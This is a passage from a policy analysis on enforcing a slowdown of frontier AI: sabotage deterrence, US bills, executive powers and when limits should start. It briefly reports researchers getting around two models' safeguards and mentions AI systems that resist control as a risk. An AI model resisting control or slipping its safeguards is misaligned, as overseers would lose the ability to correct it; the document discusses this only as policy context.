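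Freezing hardware seems the most practical starting point if governments are unsure which danger is greater, because it is the easiest to reverse. Plan A becomes more attractive if inspectors have good reason to believe a large secret project exists and governments have shown they can destroy compute quickly. Dismantling the supply chain makes a collapse least dangerous, but it would damage many industries that need advanced chips for other purposes.

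### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also respond to a breach without any agreement to destroy chips. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run and, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. The three argued that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

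*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* separates this prediction from a recommendation that often goes with it. The recommendation is that governments should prepare for sabotage and tell one another what would provoke each level of response. The reasoning is that if no country can build superintelligence without being sabotaged, countries have to develop AI on terms their rivals will accept, at least tacitly.

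One clear advantage of sabotage over Plan A's threat is that a government can corrupt a single training run without losing its own data centres, so it may be more willing to act. Mowshowitz treats Plan A's threat as a version of MAIM, but the two involve very different losses for the government that carries them out.

The main objection to sabotage is that it could start the conflict it is meant to prevent. *To MAIM or not to MAIM* calls the proposal unrealistic and argues that the race for AI already increases the incentive to strike a competitor's infrastructure first. A state that expects sabotage may hide its project, attack first or hurry to finish. A state that sees rapid progress abroad may not know whether the project is a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial product, and if it waits to find out, it could be too late to act. Mutually agreed inspections would reduce this uncertainty,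 so sabotage looks more useful as a backup to an agreement than as a replacement for one.

*To MAIM or not to MAIM* instead proposes deterring attacks by making AI systems harder to disable. That might make a first strike less tempting, but it would also make a violator harder to stop.

### Stability at each stage

A limit is most stable if it is set before AI research is automated. A violator still needs many human experts at that stage, so extra chips alone would not produce an intelligence explosion, and other governments would probably have months or years to respond to a breach. Sabotage also works best then, because progress depends on a few large training runs. The main danger is that governments lift the limit too early, and the overhang speeds up progress just as AI reaches the critical window.

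During the transition, the reward for cheating rises quickly because existing models can do much of a violator's research. *Additional research for Plan A* says that secret projects are much more worrying if a deal begins at the Automated Coder milestone or later. In the group's scenario, the deal begins a year earlier, so a project that hid its chips beforehand would still have to automate research with less than 1% of the world's compute. If the project already had a model that could do the research, it could start improving that model on the first day of the deal.

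After automation, even a small breach could be decisive, so enforcement depends entirely on fast detection and a credible response. Plan A would spend years at this stage, with AI at the level of top experts and a very large stock of chips. A lower ceiling on AI capability would give governments more time to respond to a breach, but less help from AI in making more powerful systems safe. If governments can't destroy or switch off a violator's compute within days, they would do better to set the ceiling below the point where AI can do most AI research, and to stop the stock of chips from growing while the ceiling is in force.

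## Choosing when to start

To enforce a slowdown, a government needs the will to start one and the laws, inspectors and equipment to carry it out. An alarming incident can change a government's mind in a day, but a new regulator may need a year or two before it can do much. A government that waits to prepare until it is sure it wants a slowdown may therefore be unable to enforce one until after AI research is automated.

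### Political will in late 2026

AI company employees published an open letter on 28 July 2026 asking for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. Choussat and Khoja report that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the same message. IFP identifies three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and building the option to pace it is a good response. It finds empirical support for the first claim but says the other two rest more on qualitative arguments.

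The companies are much less willing to slow down alone. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. According to The Next Web, the organisers of a November statement calling the company unsafe cited this decision. The law firm Haug Partners notes in *AI Regulation in Development?* that Anthropic has called for a global slowdown or even a pause, and OpenAI for mandatory evaluations. These positions are consistent if each company fears that its rivals would carry on, and only a government can remove that fear. But Anthropic's lobbying has been weaker than its public statements. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had circulated in Congress. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

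The White House changed course several times during the year. In May, hours before the planned announcement, Trump postponed an order that would have set up a 90-day testing regime for frontier models. According to CyberScoop, he said it might harm American companies competing with China. On 2 June he issued an order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed restrictions that took two of Anthropic's models offline. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September the White House published voluntary safety commitments signed by six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

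The United States and China are discussing AI but have not announced any talks on slowing it down. Axios reports that the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. An American official described one specific agreement, to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America did not find it in any written statement from the talks. IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures.

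Public pressure is growing. In September, a coalition of campaign groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory government standards. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argue that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. A campaign called Team Human demands an international agreement to slow AI down. In a poll commissioned by the newsletter Transformer, voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown, but that president will not take office until January 2029.

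Support is broad for testing and auditing, narrower for binding limits, and weak for any limit that one company or country would accept alone.

### The bills before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

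| Bill | Who tests models | Rules on release | Direct limits on the pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies need approval first | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | No |

The SAFE AI Act matters most for a slowdown because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to frontier models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so the law would cover the stage at which a new model first speeds up research.

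The drawback is that most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. The bill is also at an early stage. Its three sponsors published an outline on 19 November and said they were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). It has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

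Congress can write AI bills quickly, but passing them takes longer. Members introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, seven weeks after publishing its discussion draft (*Congress moves at tech pace*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had three more, including a "kill switch" bill and a proposed ban on superintelligence, with no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc (2026), *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a strong law, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

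### What existing powers could do sooner

In June the US government forced two frontier models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline in about a day. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Around 24 hours later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the public got Fable 5 back after 18 days.

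Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a broad launch 12 days later. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the threat of similar treatment now makes "voluntary" review compulsory in practice.

Both interventions controlled who could use a model, but neither limited research. Anthropic's American employees could have kept training new models during the 18 days, and the company could have used the idle chips for experiments. A slowdown would need an order covering what companies do internally.

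Some existing laws might support a slowdown. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, as likely to be the most useful. Export rules rank next, followed by emergency powers over foreign economic dealings, conditions on federal funding, and consumer protection law. The memo concludes that a robust oversight system would almost certainly need new legislation.

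Courts might also reject these uses. According to a legal analysis Rasser cites, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server, so the government may not be able to treat the exchange as an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued 11 days after the June order. Lawfare found it unclear what law would let a president compel companies to submit models for vetting. Besides free-speech claims, Mark and Scher expect challenges under administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment, including claims that an approval system denies companies due process.

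The AI Futures Project accepts that some of its proposals might need Congress, but it thinks the government could already impose a limit with little preparation. The events of June support that view for a short, simple order that companies choose not to fight. Such an order could give Congress a few months to act, but a slowdown lasting years would need a firmer legal basis.

### Starting at once

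The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that its draft agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that AI progress could make it insufficient. MIRI therefore favors starting as soon as possible.

Suppose a violator in January 2027 would need 10,000 H100-class chips to train a dangerous model in a month. If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, it would need only about 320 by July 2028:

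10,000 ÷ 10^1.5 ≈ 320

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site's power use would fall from 14 megawatts to less than half a megawatt. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, 1,900 chips would be enough. Waiting eighteen months could therefore turn a site that inspectors have some chance of finding into one they would almost certainly miss.

Starting too early is also easier to correct than starting too late, because a government can lift a limit that proves unnecessary but can't recall a research-capable model that thousands of people have downloaded.

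Critics can reply that a premature slowdown does harm even if it can be reversed. IFP lists faster economic growth and new medicines among the benefits that more advanced AI could bring. A hard start would also come before better verification tools were ready, so governments might have to close many data centres, and voters might turn against the policy before the greatest danger arrived.

The most immediate obstacle is that MIRI's agreement requires the United States and China to take part, and neither government is publicly negotiating anything like it. Choussat and Khoja believe political will could appear quickly if AI caused mass unemployment or helped terrorists, because both countries would face the same threat. They also argue that intervening mildly early on would make drastic intervention unnecessary later. They may be right, but this doesn't help governments decide what to do before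 such a shock, which might come only after AI research is automated.

MIRI makes a strong argument that an agreement will become harder to enforce over time. This supports opening negotiations now and keeping records of chips from the factory onwards, which would keep an agreement feasible for longer. It is a weaker argument for the US stopping alone, since China would probably catch up within about a year.

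### Starting by the Automated Coder milestone

The AI Futures Project is confident that the US should be slowing AI aggressively by roughly the Automated Coder milestone. Some of its members think slowing AI that aggressively today would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only weakly good. They disagree partly because they expect the milestone to arrive at different times.

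An earlier start mostly adds time before the milestone, so its value depends on how much of the risk comes before the milestone rather than after. The effect on America's lead over China is also uncertain, because it depends on whether American companies improve their security in the meantime.

There are practical reasons not to aim for the latest acceptable date:

- A government that plans to act at the milestone may change its mind before then.
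- By the time everyone agrees that companies have reached it, they may have passed more dangerous milestones too.
- An early, moderate limit sets a precedent and teaches officials how to run a stricter one.

All members of the group therefore support pilots now. They would begin with a rule requiring companies to use 5 to 20% of their compute for published safety research. The government could also choose auditors in advance and decide what they may see. If it isn't ready to require anything, it could still test whether auditors can check how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

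The group wrote this in August, and added that acting aggressively at once seemed good if the milestone was very near. Its November forecasts put even the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. By the group's reasoning, the deadline for a serious slowdown has therefore moved to some time in 2027, perhaps the start of the year.

Forecasts of the milestone can change by a year or more in three months, which is a reasonable argument against using it as a legal trigger. But this isn't a reason to delay, because an unreliable forecast could be too late as easily as too early. Governments could instead set a calendar date for the first limits and adjust their strictness as evidence comes in.

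### Saving restraint for the critical window

felipecalerof would have governments save their strictest limits for the critical window, the stage just before AI becomes dangerous. An earlier pause would also delay the evidence that shows where the window is.

The window opens at different times for different risks. For unemployment, it may open when AI starts to displace workers, since voters will then support measures such as compensation. For AI systems that resist control, it may open earlier or later. Governments may not recognize a window while they are in it, so felipecalerof proposes a limit that starts before the window, continues through it, and becomes stricter or looser as evidence arrives. He would also let capabilities rise again once researchers had learned most of what they could at the current level. Waiting longer would add little useful preparation and give thieves more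 time to steal models.

This argument concerns the value of time and says little about whether a limit would work. Let V be the value of a month of slowdown inside the window, counting a month today as 1. Let q₁ be the chance that a limit can be enforced today and q₂ the chance that it can be enforced in the window. Saving a month of restraint for later is better only if:

V × q₂ > q₁

If a limit has an 80% chance of working now and a 20% chance after most research is automated, a month under the limit then must be worth more than four months now to justify waiting. These figures are illustrative. The later months could easily be worth that much if they determined whether researchers could make AI safe, but they could be worth nothing if nobody could enforce the limit.

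A country acting alone can probably pause for only three to nine months without losing its lead, so it has to choose when to use them. Any months it uses early won't be available during the critical window. An international agreement doesn't have this limit, because it slows the followers too. The US therefore has a much stronger reason to save its pause for the critical window if it acts alone than if it acts with China.

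Even then, a government can save its strictest limits for later without postponing everything else. It could appoint auditors, measure companies' research compute and set a loose cap well before the window, then tighten the cap when necessary. It would lose little of its lead by doing this, and it would already have enforced its rules by the time the window opened.

### Preparing, and acting only if companies cross a threshold

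IFP would prepare for a slowdown now but start one only if a company's automated research crossed a risk threshold. The think tank proposes that early policies meet five conditions:

1. They target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
2. They don't slow the spread of existing AI, and ideally speed it up.
3. They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears.
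4. They don't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. They don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

The evidence for a dangerous acceleration is still mixed, so people who disagree about the future could accept this approach, since anyone who doubts that automation will speed up AI progress much should expect companies never to reach the threshold. IFP also fears what an unprepared government might do in a panic. It gives the example of a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also deprive safety researchers of computing power.

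The weakness is that a threshold gives useful protection only if the time between crossing it and reaching serious danger is longer than the time needed to respond. In Chan and colleagues' model, research takes about seven and a half months to go from twice its starting pace to ten times. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If a government took that long to confirm that the pace had doubled, it would have about five months left to impose a limit. A law that then took 18 months to come into force would be more than a year too late.

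IFP acknowledges the problem by asking how long policymakers would have if progress stayed exponential. Its proposals to fund CAISI, require transparency and build verification tools in advance would help the government respond faster. The plan would be safer if Congress also passed the emergency limits beforehand, to take effect automatically once a threshold was crossed. Otherwise the government would have to win a political argument during the same five months, while companies disputed the measurements.

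The threshold also needs to come before AI has automated research, because a limit that applied only afterward would have to restrain companies when the reward for cheating was greatest. A threshold at the first clear acceleration would produce more false alarms, but a government could respond to those with a temporary, moderate cap.

### Objections to building the machinery at all

Some people would reject even preparation. Their three main reasons are quite different, and accepting one doesn't require accepting the others.

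**Abuse.** The Cato Institute (2026) expects the government to use a model approval system to punish companies it dislikes, and warns that the risk is particularly high because AI can produce political speech. This fear is credible because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in 2026. Rasser says an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other.

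However, the government used these powers without any new agency or law. Rasser concludes that without a proper institution, companies are exposed to secret and unpredictable decisions. He proposes an independent review agency with clear legal powers and milder remedies than a worldwide shutdown. The Center for American Progress would add mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

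That answers much of the objection, but a future administration could still weaken or ignore the safeguards. So the fear of abuse is also a reason to prefer limits that leave officials little discretion, such as compute caps.

**Doubt about the danger.** Sceptics can point out that Epoch AI had found no recent speedup in general AI capabilities as of August, and that faster coding may not lead to faster discovery. If they are right, a slowdown would delay useful products without any benefit. Preparing for a slowdown costs much less than imposing one. The $84 million a year that IFP wants for CAISI is less than 0.2% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. But regulators tend to outlast the reasons for creating them. An expiry date would address this concern by making Congress re-examine the evidence after, say, three years.

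**Gains for rivals.** Before Trump issued his June order, critics warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead, according to Lawfare. The prediction about licensing came largely true within weeks. The one about China is less convincing, because an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies somewhat, and the US could speed up again if China came close. The objection applies mainly to a long slowdown by one country. Developing ways to verify limits doesn't slow any company down, and the US would need them to safely accept a Chinese offer to slow down together.

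### An 18-month start from January 2027

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, its first month under new leadership, most of the law would take effect in July 2028. The table compares this date with the AI Futures Project's November forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. The last column uses Chan and colleagues' model to estimate how much research would have sped up since that milestone, assuming the milestone amounts to full automation.

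| Basis of the forecast | Superhuman AI researcher | Time before July 2028 | Speedup by July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | February 2027 | 17 months | About 10 times |
| Trend in research taste | July or September 2027 | 10 to 12 months | 2 to 3 times |
| Reported levels of automation | Late 2027 | About 7 months | 1.6 times |
| Staff estimates of their speedup | Mid-2028 | About zero | None |

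The law would arrive after the milestone on three of the four forecasts and at about the same time on the last. In the first row, inspectors would start when research was moving ten times as fast, so a six-week response would allow over a year's worth of progress at the earlier pace. Shortages of compute for experiments, which the model leaves out, could make the real speedup much smaller. But even if automation brought no further acceleration, companies working at 1.9 times the old pace would make 34 months' worth of progress during the 18-month wait.

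Other forecasts leave more time. IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, which would give a law in force by July 2028 several years to work. The law would also take effect 18 months before the latest date for the Automated Coder in the AI Futures Project's August forecasts. An 18-month start might therefore work, but a government that relied on it would be betting that the AI Futures Project's newest forecasts are too early.

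January is also an optimistic date for passing the bill, since its sponsors were still seeking advice in late November. If Congress passed it in July 2027 instead, most measures would start in January 2029, the month the next president takes office.

The emergency power would fill only part of the gap. Its sponsors describe it as a way to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That suits a model that is breaking into other companies' computers better than a gradual acceleration, in which each model helps to build the next more quickly but no single one may look like an emergency. Congress could fix this by also letting the Commerce Secretary order a temporary limit on research compute when independent auditors find that progress has passed a stated rate.

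Congress could also bring different parts of the law into force at different times. Standards for safe models and liability rules may well need 18 months of drafting and consultation. Reporting compute use and admitting auditors should not take that long, since companies already keep the records and have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December. If Congress made those duties binding within six months, a law passed in January would give auditors a legal right of entry by July 2027, in time for all but the earliest forecast. CAISI could then set a loose cap on research compute that summer and tighten it as the auditors reported what companies were doing.
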